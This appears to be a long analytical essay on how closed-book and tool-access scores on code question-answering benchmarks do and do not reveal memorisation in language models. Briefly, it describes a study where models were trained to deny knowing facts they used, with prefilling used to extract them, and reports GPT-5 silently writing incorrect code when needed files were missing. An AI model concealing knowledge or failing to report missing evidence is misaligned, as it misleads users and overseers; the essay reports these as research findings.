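Without a third measurement, people look for memorisation either in a high closed-book score or in a small gap between the closed-book and tool-access scores. These two signs can suggest different models as the most likely to have memorised the material. On Code-QA-Bench's code-derivable tasks, Claude has the highest closed-book score of the four models and Gemini-3.1-Pro has the third highest. Gemini has the smallest gap, but mainly because it scored much lower than the others when given access to the code.

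The gap is (1 − m)(t − g), so it shrinks when the model recalls more, but also when it guesses better or uses tools worse. *Divide, Conquer and Combine* attributes the low multi-modal gain on its hardest images to the last of these causes, since the models scored poorly even when they could see the images.

Tools may also not help much with the questions. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) compared closed-book and search-assisted answers on several benchmarks, counting a question as solved if any of four attempts was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, Seed 2.0 solved 50.2% without tools and only 8.0 points more with them. Searching the web probably doesn't help much with questions that mostly require reasoning.

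The closed-book score is a better guide to memory than the gap between the two scores because fewer things affect it. It also sets a tighter limit on m. In the example above, the closed-book score limits m to 0.5, while a gap of 0.4 alone would only limit it to 0.6. A low score is stronger evidence than a high one. If the model tried to answer and still scored 0.1, it can't have recalled much. A high score could come from recall or good guessing, so *LiveBrowseComp* warns that answering without tools "does not prove memorization".

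The condition that the model tried to answer matters. Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, ran three models on MMStar with and without the images. Without the images, 67.5% of gpt-5-nano's responses contained no option that the software could read, compared with 10.3% with them. A low closed-book score reveals little about a model's memory when so many of its responses contain no readable answer.

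Zhang and colleagues use both the level and the gap when they call DeepSeek-V4-Pro a "strong code reader, weak memorizer". But DeepSeek and Claude scored almost the same with the code, so DeepSeek's larger gap (0.450, against 0.331) comes almost entirely from its lower closed-book score and is not a separate finding about memory.

Treating the scores as shares of right answers, the label holds under one assumption and fails under another:

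| Assumption | Model | m | g | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both guess equally well | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Both guess equally well | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Both recall equally much | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.84 |
| Both recall equally much | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.85 |

If the two models guess equally well, DeepSeek recalls less and is slightly better at reading code it doesn't remember. If they recall the same amount, Claude is better at guessing and they read about equally well. Claude may well be better at guessing, since it wrote the reference answers.

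Results on BrowseComp, a set of hard questions that call for web research, offer some outside evidence for the label. Without tools, DeepSeek solved 20.4%, the lowest figure that *LiveBrowseComp* reports for any model on any of its four older benchmarks, and MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5%. With search, their scores were close, at 69.8% for DeepSeek (a gain of 49.4 points) and 73.0% for MiniMax (a gain of 28.5). Claude played no part in writing the questions. But they are about facts on the web, and a model that has memorised few of those may still have memorised a lot about Django.

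The scores support the label "strong code reader" for DeepSeek better than they support "weak memorizer". Even if DeepSeek recalled as many answers as its closed-book score allows, its t would be about 0.81. "Low closed-book score" would be a safer description than "weak memorizer".

### Four outcomes for each question

Averages also discard what happened on each question. Each question has four possible outcomes, and the original example of 50 and 90 right answers could divide up like this:

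| | Right with tools | Wrong with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Right from memory | 45 | 5 |
| Wrong from memory | 45 | 5 |

The 40-point gap is the 45 questions the model got right only with tools, minus the 5 it got right only without them. The averages would be the same if it had gained 40 and lost none, or gained 50 and lost 10. A developer would want to know how many answers were lost, because they may show a problem with the tools.

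The table also narrows the range for m a little. If having tools never makes the model get a recalled answer wrong, all the recalled answers must be among the 45 that were right both times, so m is at most 0.45.

The table contains a further hint about memory. If the model recalled nothing, and its success on a question with tools were unrelated to its success without them, we would expect the outcomes shown, since half of the 90 questions solved with tools would also be right without them. If it recalled 37.5% of the answers and its results on the rest were similarly unrelated, about 48 questions would be right both times, 42 only with tools, 2 only without tools and 8 never. But some questions are easy in both conditions and some are hard in both, which also raises the number right both times and the number never right. With only 100 questions, the difference between 5 and 2 questions right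 only without tools could also easily be chance.

An unchanged result on a question doesn't imply memory either. In Degtiarev and colleagues' audit of MMStar, the three models' average accuracy was the same with and without the image on 303 of the 1,500 questions. Those questions may still need the image, because all three models were wrong both times on 164 of them. All three were right without the image on only 26.

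Some answers will change between right and wrong by chance, because a model can answer the same question differently on another run. Ning and Li (2026), in *Same Agent, Different Answers*, gave a model documents from a small collection and then from a larger one, and asked it 400 factual questions twice with each. Accuracy fell by only 1.5 percentage points, but out of 800 comparisons, 46 answers stopped matching the reference and 34 started to. Answers differed in meaning 21.1% of the time between collections and 10.9% of the time between repeated runs on the same collection. A benchmark that runs each condition once will therefore record some gains and losses that tools did not cause. Repeating both conditions shows how many to expect.

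### Statistical significance

Zhang and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for the gap between closed-book and code-only scores on the code-derivable tasks. They calculated these by paired resampling, which estimates how much a result depends on the particular questions in the benchmark. Software draws 528 questions at random from the 528 in the set, allowing repeats, so some questions appear several times and others not at all. It keeps each question's two scores together, calculates the gap for the new set and repeats the process 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the gaps form a confidence interval, and the p-value is the share of resamples in which the gap crosses zero.

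Pairing the scores by question usually makes the estimate of the gap more precise, because a question that is hard in one condition tends to be hard in the other. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls this improvement "free" when two models answer the same questions, and the same reasoning applies to one model in two conditions. For the 100 questions in the table, the gap is 0.40, with a 95% interval of about 0.29 to 0.51. If the model had gained 40 correct answers and lost none, the interval would be about 0.30 to 0.50.

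*Adding Error Bars to Evals* also recommends a correction when questions come in related groups. Code-QA-Bench has 72 questions about Django, and a model that knows Django well will probably answer many of them well from memory. Resampling individual questions ignores this, so the published intervals may be too narrow for predicting how the models would do on other repositories. The gaps are so large that they would very likely remain significant with the correction.

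Since the model and the questions are the same in both conditions, a tiny p-value is good evidence that giving the model tools raised its score. It gives no evidence of why the score was lower without them, or of how much of the closed-book score came from memory. Degtiarev and colleagues draw this distinction for MMStar. They estimated that 17.0% of its questions would show no gain from the image by coincidence, and found that 20.2% did. The p-value for the excess was 0.001, but they write that the excess "does not identify which underlying mechanism produced it".

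A larger benchmark would not help determine how many answers the model recalled. With 10,000 questions and the same proportions, the interval for the gap between the two scores would shrink to about 0.39 to 0.41, but the model could still have recalled none of the answers or nearly half of them.

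## Why a model can score well without having memorised the repository

A model can use general knowledge to correctly answer questions about a project it has never seen. For example, if asked where a Python project keeps its tests, it can guess a folder called `tests` and usually be right.

*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025) gives a rough idea of how far inference can go. Models had to name the file containing a bug from the bug report, without seeing the repository or a list of its files. The best accuracy was 76% on SWE-bench Verified and 53% on repositories outside SWE-bench. The paper treats this drop as a sign of possible contamination or memorisation, but 53% is still high for models that couldn't see the files.

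If 53% were a pure guessing rate, the formula m = (C − g)/(1 − g) would put the share of recalled answers on SWE-bench Verified at about 0.49. This estimate is too low if the models also remembered some of the other repositories, and too high if the SWE-bench bugs are easier to locate. The two best results may also come from different models.

Questions from real users can be just as easy to answer without the code. *RepoProbe* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected questions from GitHub Discussions, where users of a project ask how it works. After several rounds of automatic filtering, human annotators inspected the remaining questions and discarded more than half, most often because a person could answer them without understanding the repository. The annotators relied on their own judgement and did not measure closed-book scores, but the result suggests that a benchmark will contain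 many such questions unless someone removes them.

### Questions about other software

StackRepoQA can be used to compare questions about a project with unrelated questions. In *Beyond Code Snippets*, Alebachew, Vaishampayan and colleagues (2026) built it from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. They searched the site for the names of popular Java projects and sampled up to ten questions for each, which gave 1,318 questions matched to 134 projects. The reference answer is the one the original asker accepted. An experienced Java developer found that 249 of the questions were not about the matched project, for instance because its name had come up in another context, and the researchers kept these as a control group.

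Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both from 2024, answered 482 of the questions from memory, and the same two models judged the answers on a scale from 1 to 10. The average was 6.73 on related questions and 7.27 on unrelated ones. The difference was not statistically significant, and there is no sign that the models did better on the matched projects. A model can apparently score about 7 without knowing the matched repository.

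A model that has not memorised the repository may still need specific knowledge to score well. A question unrelated to the repository can be about another famous library, and the models had probably trained on Stack Overflow. Alebachew and colleagues attribute much of the closed-book performance to memorised question-answer pairs, which would be question contamination. They point to lower scores when the models had to rely on retrieved code alone, lower scores on questions from after the training cutoff, and answers that nearly reproduced the accepted ones.

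Some of those near-copies are weak evidence. In a question about Ebean, a database library, GPT-4o or Claude repeated the accepted advice to replace the type `int` with `Integer`. Java programmers often give this advice because an `Integer`, unlike an `int`, can be empty. In another question, about the testing tool WireMock, the model used the accepted answer's phrase "Stateful Behaviour". WireMock's documentation uses that phrase as a heading, so the model could have learned it there.

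The choice of judge affected scores more than the choice of questions. On the related questions, Claude's answers averaged 7.21 when GPT-4o judged them and 5.88 when Claude did, a difference of 1.33 points. The difference between the unrelated and related questions was 0.54 points.

### Clues in the question

A question can also reveal part of its answer. One Code-QA-Bench question asks where SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, calls the function `ipartfrac` and how the data then passes through `migcdex`, `igcdex` and `gcdext`. The question names four of the functions in the chain that the answer is supposed to trace.

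A model can also infer the mathematics from the names. "Partfrac" suggests partial fractions, and "gcdex" suggests the extended Euclidean algorithm for greatest common divisors. Suppose the task is to write 1/255 as a sum of fractions with denominators 3, 5 and 17. The standard method multiplies the denominators to get 255, divides 255 by each of them to get 85, 51 and 15, and passes these three numbers to the extended algorithm. Two of the required points that Zhang and colleagues print for this question describe those steps. A model that knows number theory could work out most of both without having seen SymPy. It would have more trouble with the remaining printed point, that the call comes from a method for rewriting cosines as square roots.

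Zhang and colleagues told the question-writing model not to mention file paths, directory names or line numbers, but they allowed function names. Three of the four example questions in their appendix contain at least one function name. The fourth asks how pytest combines multiple exceptions, so the reader already knows that it does.

Clues such as function names raise the closed-book score, but their effect on the gap between the closed-book and tool-access scores is less certain. A function name also helps a model with tools, because it is a good search term.

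Bug reports can also give away the answer. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual analysis of 251 fixes written by a GPT-4 agent for SWE-bench, which found the complete solution in the bug report in 32.67% of cases. *BenchChecker* (2026) examined 25 bugs that models failed to fix and whose official fixes the models had not seen. None of the reports spelled out a solution, but 15 of the bugs also needed changes in several files, which may be the real reason the models failed.

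Rewording a question can leave its clues in place. When Chen and colleagues reworded task descriptions, a second model checked that each new version kept all the information that defined the task. The small effect of their rewording is therefore weak evidence of how much such clues contribute to a score.

### Points for style and detail

A closed-book answer can earn a respectable total while being mostly wrong. The scores of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the five qualities in SWE-QA-Pro, each out of 10, show how:

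| Quality | Closed-book | Tool-access | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 3.34 | 7.34 | 4.00 |
| Completeness | 2.74 | 7.36 | 4.62 |
| Relevance | 8.65 | 8.88 | 0.23 |
| Clarity | 8.12 | 9.03 | 0.91 |
| Reasoning | 4.84 | 8.06 | 3.22 |

Relevance and clarity make up 61% of the closed-book total. The judge's instructions define relevance as staying on topic and clarity as fluent, precise expression, so an answer can score well on both without being true. Claude's closed-book total is 68% of its tool-access total, but only 41% when just correctness and completeness are counted.

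In one example from Lyu and colleagues, the question is how a project sends its test-coverage data to an outside reporting service. GPT-4o answered that it had found no explicit command for this, although a configuration file contains one. The judge gave the answer 2 points each for correctness and completeness and 4 for reasoning, but 6 for relevance and 8 for clarity, for a total of 22 out of 50.

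When Lyu and colleagues trained their own model, they rewarded it three times as much for correctness as for clarity, to discourage fluent but wrong answers. But the benchmark's totals count all five qualities equally. With the training weights, Claude's closed-book average would fall from 5.54 to 5.06 out of 10, and the gap between its closed-book and tool-access scores would widen from 2.60 to 2.91.

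Style can also change which model seems to remember most. GPT-4.1 has the highest closed-book total on SWE-QA-Pro, 1.05 points above Claude Sonnet 4.5, but this lead comes entirely from its relevance and clarity scores. Claude scores higher on correctness and completeness combined, 6.08 to 5.80. This weakens the evidence that the benchmark's filter disadvantaged the models used in it, because that evidence depended mostly on GPT-4.1's total.

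A stricter scale lowers tool-access scores as well. Yang and colleagues compared the five-quality method with a checklist that reserves nine of its ten points for specific facts. With tools, GPT-5.2 scored 91.3% on the five-quality method and 76.3% on the checklist. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 85.4% and 71.8%, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 82.2% and 65.6%. The checklist scores also varied less when the judge repeated the marking. In one case under the five-quality method, the judge gave Claude 50% when it treated a claim as an error and 90% when it treated the same claim as a useful addition.

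Code-QA-Bench doesn't score clarity or reasoning because Zhang and colleagues care more about accurate facts than about prose. However, its specificity criterion can still reward inaccurate answers, because its instructions ask the judge whether an answer refers to specific files and functions, but not whether they are the right ones. On the 100 documentation-dependent tasks, the four models scored between 3.54 and 4.05 out of 5 for specificity without seeing any files. Some of the names they gave were probably memorised from the project, but others may have been plausible inventions or repeated from the question.

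The published marks for these tasks make it possible to recalculate the scores from accuracy and completeness alone:

| Model | Closed-book, all three criteria | Closed-book, without specificity | Gap, all three criteria | Gap, without specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.682 | 0.618 | 0.191 | 0.195 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.557 | 0.481 | 0.310 | 0.336 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.639 | 0.577 | 0.220 | 0.227 |
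| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.636 | 0.599 | 0.204 | 0.179 |
| Mean | 0.629 | 0.569 | 0.231 | 0.234 |

Specificity inflates the mean closed-book score by 0.06, and that score is a better guide to memory than the gap. It hardly affects the mean gap, which is the average gain from reading code. The gap can change more for individual models, growing by 8% for DeepSeek and shrinking by 12% for Gemini.

Zhang and colleagues defend the specificity criterion on two grounds. First, they consider concrete file and function names the main evidence that an agent explored the code instead of writing something vague and plausible. That is reasonable for an agent with tools, but a closed-book model gets most of the points without exploring anything. Second, they report that leaving specificity out changes the gain from code access by less than 3%, which the recalculated mean confirms. They conclude that the gain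 comes almost entirely from accuracy and completeness, but this doesn't follow. Specificity contributes a third of the extra points, and the gain barely changes without it because all three criteria rise by similar amounts.

### When a competitor writes the reference answers

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the reference answers for Code-QA-Bench, which may explain part of its lead in closed-book scores. When tested, it may include the same facts it chose for the reference answers, and so cover the required points better than another model with equal knowledge.

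Zhang and colleagues reply that the judge comes from a different company, that the list restricts marking to factual points, and that Claude wrote the answers with access to documentation that the code-only condition removes. Their main evidence is that DeepSeek, which had no part in writing the tasks, matches Claude in the code-only condition. This is a good reply for tool-access scores, because both models can find the facts they need in the code, but it doesn't settle the closed-book comparison, where Claude leads DeepSeek by 0.118. They themselves suggest that Claude's authorship explains why it, unlike the other models, gained clearly from documentation on tasks that were not supposed to need it.

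The scores on separate criteria give the suspicion some support. On the documentation-dependent tasks, Gemini's closed-book answers score higher than Claude's for accuracy, at 3.28 against 3.05. Claude leads on completeness, which measures coverage of the required points, with 3.13 against 2.75 for Kimi in second place. The pattern is similar on SWE-QA-Pro, whose reference answers began as drafts by Claude Code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the highest closed-book completeness, but GPT-4.1 is slightly ahead on correctness.

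Shared authorship would produce this pattern, but so would writing longer answers, which cover more points and contain more mistakes. Human annotators also revised the SWE-QA-Pro answers, which should have weakened any advantage from shared authorship. Yang and colleagues avoided part of the problem by not testing Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wrote their checklists, but they did test three other Claude models.

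### Knowledge that a closed-book test misses

The closed-book score can also understate what a model has memorised, because the model may reply that it cannot see the repository, or give a cautious general answer when it could have named the function. The rule that m cannot exceed the closed-book score therefore applies only to what the model recalled in its answers.

A model may know a fact even if it denies knowing it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model wrote replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The most effective ways of extracting such facts relied on prefilling, in which the tester writes the first words of the model's reply and lets the model continue. Because these models were trained to conceal facts, the experiment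 doesn't show how often an ordinary model fails to share what it knows.

*Inside-Out* (2025) looked for unexpressed knowledge in three language models, using 1,700 closed-book questions. It compared a method that ranks possible answers using a model's internal state with methods that rank them using its outputs. The internal method was more accurate in every model, with an average relative gap of 40%. A model may represent the difference between a right and a wrong answer without being able to write the right one, so the gap doesn't mean that closed-book scores are 40% too low.

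Persistent questioning can recover a lot of text from a model. In OpenAI's investigation of SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 had 15 turns to question each model about a task. It could change the instructions, the question and the opening words of the model's reply, based on what had worked so far. It asked Claude Opus 4.5 about Astropy, an astronomy library, and began the reply with words that promised a precise answer. Claude named the right file and method and reproduced a comment from the code word for word. A single plain question about Astropy's tables might not have drawn this out.

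GPT-5 had access to the correct fix and could have revealed parts of it, so OpenAI used another model to check for leaks and then reviewed the published examples by hand. OpenAI chose those examples because they were strong, so they don't show how common such recall is.

Chen and colleagues had experts reveal each task description piece by piece and count only details that the model had not yet been shown. They found clear signs of leakage in more than 65% of tasks, but these include cases where a model named the right file or described the logic of the fix, which a good programmer can sometimes infer. For each model, more than 18% of tasks reached the strongest level, where the model produced parts of the actual fix or details of the tests. This lower figure is better evidence of memorisation, because exact lines of code are much harder to guess.

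Scoring a model on the best of four attempts at an ordinary question will pick up more hidden knowledge than scoring a single attempt, but also many more lucky guesses. If the model has a 20% chance of guessing the answer, and its attempts are independent, it has a 59% chance of being right at least once in four attempts.

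## Why tool access changes scores for reasons other than memory

Llama-3.3-70B and Devstral Small 2 score almost the same from memory on SWE-QA-Pro, at 24.32 and 25.44 out of 50. With tools, Devstral rises to 37.30 and Llama falls to 23.73. A difference in memory can hardly explain this gap, since the closed-book scores are so close. Skill with tools is a more likely cause. Devstral's developers trained it to work as a coding agent, whereas Llama is a general-purpose model, and Lyu and colleagues found that Llama used the tools poorly.

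With access to the files, Llama's marks for correctness, completeness and reasoning rose by 1.29 points in total, but its marks for relevance and clarity fell by 1.88.

Training can also change the gap. Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on 1,000 records of Claude Sonnet 4.5 answering questions with tools, and then on 464 more questions by rewarding good answers. Its tool-access score rose from 30.03 to 35.39 and its closed-book score fell from 26.61 to 24.34, so the gap grew from 3.42 to 11.05. The model probably learned to search. It may also have learned what judges like, since the rewards covered the same five qualities as the benchmark, but that should have raised its closed-book score too. Reading the small initial gap as a sign of memorisation would imply, less plausibly, that Qwen3-8B had memorised the repositories and that the training made it forget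 them.

### Budgets and ceilings

The benchmark maker decides how long an agent may search. SWE-QA-Pro allows 25 turns and a context window of 32,000 tokens, while Code-QA-Bench allows 60 turns. A context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once, and a token is a word or part of a word. Tight limits lower scores more for models that search inefficiently than for models that go straight to the right file.

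Agents can differ greatly in how many tokens they use to complete the same tasks. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) gave several coding agents the same artificial tasks. Claude Opus and the smaller Claude Haiku both passed every test, but Opus took in about 459,000 tokens over the run and Haiku took in 5.7 million, because an agent resends its whole conversation at every turn. A limit of one million tokens would probably have stopped Haiku but not Opus, and their scores would then have differed for a reason unrelated to what either model knew.

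Scores also bunch together near the top of the scale. On Code-QA-Bench's code-derivable tasks, three of the four models score above 0.87 with the code, which Zhang and colleagues describe as close to a practical ceiling. If the ceiling is about 0.90, Claude Opus 4.6 can gain at most 0.34 over its closed-book score of 0.560, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro can gain 0.46 over its 0.442. Their actual gains are 0.331 and 0.450. A higher closed-book score therefore leaves a model less room to gain, however well it reads code. Zhang and colleagues suggest tighter search budgets to spread the scores out again, which would also shrink the gains.

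One way to allow for the limited room is to divide the gap by the distance between the closed-book score and a perfect score. In the simple algebra for right and wrong answers, both of these contain the factor (1 − m), so m, the share of answers the model recalls, cancels out:

(T − C) / (1 − C) = (t − g) / (1 − g)

What remains is t and g, the model's success with and without tools on questions whose answers it doesn't recall. For the code-derivable tasks, the results are:

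| Model | Gap | Room above the closed-book score | Share of the room gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.331 | 0.440 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.450 | 0.558 | 0.81 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.359 | 0.486 | 0.74 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.290 | 0.518 | 0.56 |

Claude's and Gemini's gaps differ by only 0.041, but Claude achieves three quarters of the improvement available to it and Gemini little more than half. Gemini's gap therefore seems to be small because it has trouble using the tools, though the code-derivable scores are graded and fit the algebra only roughly.

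### Gemini's trouble with documentation

Gemini scored lower on the code-derivable tasks with documentation (0.755) than without it (0.772), although documentation should help an agent or at worst make no difference. The other three models all did slightly better with documentation. Gemini's drop has a p-value of 0.004, which just misses the 0.003 threshold that Zhang and colleagues set because they were making 16 comparisons.

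Their explanation is that documentation draws Gemini towards README files and manuals that don't contain the answer, which uses up its turns. Counting the turns Gemini spent on those files would test this. The instructions may also have contributed. Zhang and colleagues told the agent to begin by searching for relevant documentation in the documented condition, and to work from the structure of the code in the code-only condition. Gemini may have lost points by following the first instruction, which was poor advice for these questions because the auditor had made them answerable from code alone. On the 100 documentation-dependent tasks, where the same advice was good, Gemini gained 0.053 from documentation.

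The effect is small, but it changes the gap without changing the closed-book score. Gemini's gap is 0.290 in the code-only condition and 0.273 in the documented one.

### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

StackRepoQA includes an experiment that looks like a more direct test of memory. Alebachew and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet two tools and told it to ignore its built-in knowledge. One tool retrieved the five pieces of code closest in meaning to the question. The other queried a database recording which classes and methods call, contain or extend one another. A supervising agent could use each tool up to three times before another agent wrote the answer.

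The scores on questions related to the repositories, out of 10, were:

| Condition | Score |
|---|---|
| Closed-book | 6.54 |
| File search only | 5.66 |
| Structure database only | 6.12 |
| Both tools, ignoring built-in knowledge | 6.11 |
| Both tools, using built-in knowledge | 6.95 |

The paper's text also gives 6.07 for the last condition, but the two judges' scores reported elsewhere in the paper, 6.45 and 7.45, average 6.95.

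Claude scored lower when it was given code and told to ignore its built-in knowledge (6.11) than when it answered from memory without the code (6.54). Alebachew and colleagues infer that it had memorised many of the question-answer pairs. They may well be right, but weak retrieval would also produce this result. Five pieces of code from a large project can easily leave out the relevant one, and some answers aren't in the project's code at all. For example, one StackRepoQA question is about an error that occurs when a program built with the Dropwizard framework inserts data into a Cassandra database. Answering it requires knowing how Cassandra is configured and how it works with Dropwizard. Telling Claude to ignore its built-in knowledge rules out this general knowledge as well as any memorised answer.

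GPT-4o's results show how much tool access could lower a score by itself. Its score fell from 6.93 closed-book to about 5.2 with tools, even though it was allowed to use its own knowledge as well. That drop is four times the one from which Alebachew and colleagues infer memorisation in Claude.

The judging makes the comparison of 6.11 with 6.54 even less reliable. Two judges marked each answer in the main experiments, but Alebachew and colleagues exempt this set from that rule, so 6.11 may come from one judge. If that judge was Claude, the closed-book score to compare it with is 5.88, and tools raised the score by 0.23 points. If it was GPT-4o, the closed-book score is 7.21, and the score fell by 1.10 points with tools.

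The two conditions that used the same tools make a better comparison. Allowing built-in knowledge raised the score from 6.11 to 6.95. Retrieval quality cannot explain this 0.84 difference unless the instruction not to use built-in knowledge also changed how the agents searched. But the difference includes the effect of all the knowledge the instruction suppressed, including general knowledge of Java.

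Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, encountered the same problem with questions about facts from Wikidata. With no facts in the prompt, six models averaged 0.299 on a measure of word overlap with the correct answer. When Canedo told them to use only the provided facts, of which there were none, they averaged 0.035. An earlier version of the experiment gave this instruction only when facts were present, and seemed to show that facts made answers worse on questions needing three or four steps of reasoning. Canedo retracted that finding. With the same instruction in both conditions, the facts helped on questions of up to three steps, and the result for four steps was inconclusive.

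StackRepoQA compares an instructed condition with an uninstructed one in the same way. Its closed-book score of 6.54 is more comparable with the 6.95 Claude got when it could use both tools and knowledge. By that comparison, the score rises by 0.41 with tool access.

Telling a model to ignore what it remembers can also fail to remove the effect of memory. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked nine models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to forecast events that had already happened, using only what people knew before January 2023. The models did much better on events from before their training cutoffs than on later ones. The instruction closed only 48% of that difference, even though the models' written reasoning rarely mentioned knowledge they were supposed to ignore. Claude's score of 6.11 may therefore still partly reflect memory, and Claude may also have failed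 to use general knowledge that a developer would want it to use.

### How memory guides a search

Ordinary tool-access tests don't require the model to ignore what it knows, and its memory can affect which searches it makes. The pilot study for *LiveBrowseComp*, published in May 2026 ahead of a set of new questions about recent events, examined this effect in web searches.

In the first of the study's three parts, a closed-book test, models solved up to 44.5% of BrowseComp. *LiveBrowseComp* cautions that such success "does not prove memorization", but the result does rule out search as the source of the answers.

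For the other two parts, the researchers used BrowseComp-Plus, a version of the benchmark with a fixed library of documents. Its makers labelled the documents for each question as supporting the answer, irrelevant, or superficially relevant but unhelpful. This let the researchers trace where the key information in each search query first appeared. For every model they traced, the key information in more than half of the queries first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a document it had found. The share passed 60% in the later rounds of a search, when one might expect more queries to draw on the documents. After a model retrieved a supporting document, it used the evidence within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

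Finally, the researchers removed every supporting document but left the search tool running. The models then solved 6.2% of the questions on average, far fewer than the 26.1% they solved closed-book. MiniMax M2.5, which had the highest closed-book score, solved 8.0%, and Kimi-K2.6 dropped from 25.5% to 2.3%. *LiveBrowseComp* concludes that the models use search mainly to confirm their own guesses and do badly when they can't find confirmation.

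The instructions may also account for part of this fall. The closed-book prompt told models to make their best educated guess when uncertain. The search prompt used for most models asked for cross-checked evidence and warned against "unsupported speculation". A model that could have guessed the right answer but found nothing to support it might reasonably have withheld it. Models that ran out of steps did have to answer, but based on the information they had gathered.

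The closed-book condition also differed between models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered with its reasoning mode switched off, while the GLM and Kimi models could reason before answering. DeepSeek's low closed-book score on BrowseComp is therefore weaker evidence that it remembers little.

Irrelevant text can lower scores even without such differences in the prompt. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites experiments on six language models in which placing an unrelated passage before a question made the models abandon a learned answer more than 60% of the time. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B answered 24.0% of 200 factual questions correctly from memory and 16.5% to 17.5% with ordinary search results. Telling a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, that it could ignore unhelpful results made almost no difference. These are small models, and larger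 ones may be less affected.

StackRepoQA has a similar case for code. Some of its questions were unrelated to the repository the tools searched, and on these Claude and GPT-4o did clearly worse with search than without it. Claude's score fell from 7.48 closed-book to 6.20 with tools and knowledge (5.43 in another table in the paper), and GPT-4o's fell from 7.06 to about 4.2.

It is uncertain how much of the web result carries over to questions about the right repository, but memory very likely guides searches there too. A model that remembers that Django defines querysets in `query.py` can open that file on the first turn, even if it has forgotten which method runs the query. Such partial memory can raise the tool-access score a lot while adding little to the closed-book score, so a large gap on a famous project may overstate how well a model would read unfamiliar code.

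The collapse seems less likely to carry over to repositories, because they have a limited number of files, an agent can search those files for exact words, and on a properly built benchmark the answer is always there. Testing this would require deleting the relevant files from a well-known repository and comparing the agent's answers with its closed-book ones, which nobody seems to have done.

Mohammadi and colleagues deleted files that coding agents needed, which contained invented values that no model could have remembered. Opus reported the problem in all eight trials, while GPT-5, running in OpenAI's Codex CLI, never did and wrote incorrect code every time. This shows how agents respond to missing evidence, but not whether they would abandon something they knew. On real SWE-bench tasks, they found that how many of the related files an agent read before an edit did not predict whether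 it succeeded. Memory could explain this if the agents already knew the files they skipped. The measure could also be at fault, since it considered only files linked by import statements. Mohammadi and colleagues don't choose between the two explanations.

### When memory and the files disagree

A model trained on public code has usually seen many versions of a project, but a benchmark tests it on only one. Suppose a model remembers where an older Django release handled some task, and the developers have since moved that code. The model's closed-book answer is correct for the older release but loses points on the benchmark. With tools, the model can find the new location and correct itself. This widens the gap between the two scores, so the model appears to have memorised less than it did.

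The model may also rely on its memory rather than the files. *BeyondSWE* (2026) describes an agent fixing a bug in behave-django, a testing tool that the repository ties to old versions of Django. The agent assumed that a newer Django setting applied and searched for evidence about it without first checking the project's configuration, where it could have found which version was installed.

Varlamov and colleagues built MemToC, published in August 2026, to measure how models choose between memory and tool output. They asked each model 542 factual questions without tools and recorded whether its answers were right. They then asked the same questions again along with the output of a tool, which they had made either right or wrong. The four models trained to follow instructions, all with between 7 and 9 billion parameters, behaved as follows:

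| Answer from memory | Tool output | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Kept the right answer in 6.5% to 17.1% of cases |
| Wrong | Right | Followed the tool in 86.0% to 93.1% of cases |
| Wrong | Wrong | Repeated the tool's answer in 78.4% to 86.0% of cases |

The models followed the tool almost regardless of whether it was right. In a sample of 120 responses to wrong tool output, none mentioned that the output conflicted with what the model had said before. A 70-billion-parameter model kept its right answers somewhat more often, in 21% of cases. Changing the wording of the instructions shifted how often a given model kept its right answers by 7 to 15 percentage points, so the figures are only approximate. Varlamov and colleagues tested no proprietary models.

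On a question about a repository, a model is usually right to follow the tool, because the file on disk is by definition correct for the version in the benchmark. Following the tool causes errors when a search returns a misleading match, such as an unrelated class with the same name. Suppose a model recalls half of the answers on a benchmark and one search in ten returns a misleading match. If the model keeps its right answer after only 17% of those matches, as the best of the four small models did, it loses about 4 points out of 100 that it would have earned without tools.

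Outdated text in the repository can mislead an agent in the same way. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), a file of project conventions contradicted the existing code, and the agents Claude Code and Codex CLI followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code named the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. These agents were writing code, but if they treat old comments the same way when answering questions, outdated documentation could lower a tool-access score even when the agent has plenty of turns left.

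However, models don't always follow tool output over memory. Mohammadi and colleagues renamed parts of Pydantic, a popular Python library for checking data, and gave agents the new names. With five names changed, the agents used the new name correctly 30% of the time. With ten changed, this fell to 18%, and the share of cases in which they mixed old and new names rose from 8% to 35%. A model can copy the one short answer to a MemToC question from the tool, but to rewrite a program it must produce dozens of familiar names, and it keeps reverting to the old ones. Long answers about a repository probably fall in between. A model could read the right file and still lose accuracy points by describing parts of the code as they used to be.

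## Questions about why software was designed as it was

Developers often ask why code is the way it is. Of the 127,415 questions that Peng and colleagues extracted from GitHub issues, 23.1% were "why" questions. Closed-book scores on such questions are especially hard to interpret, because a model can often give a good reason without knowing the project.

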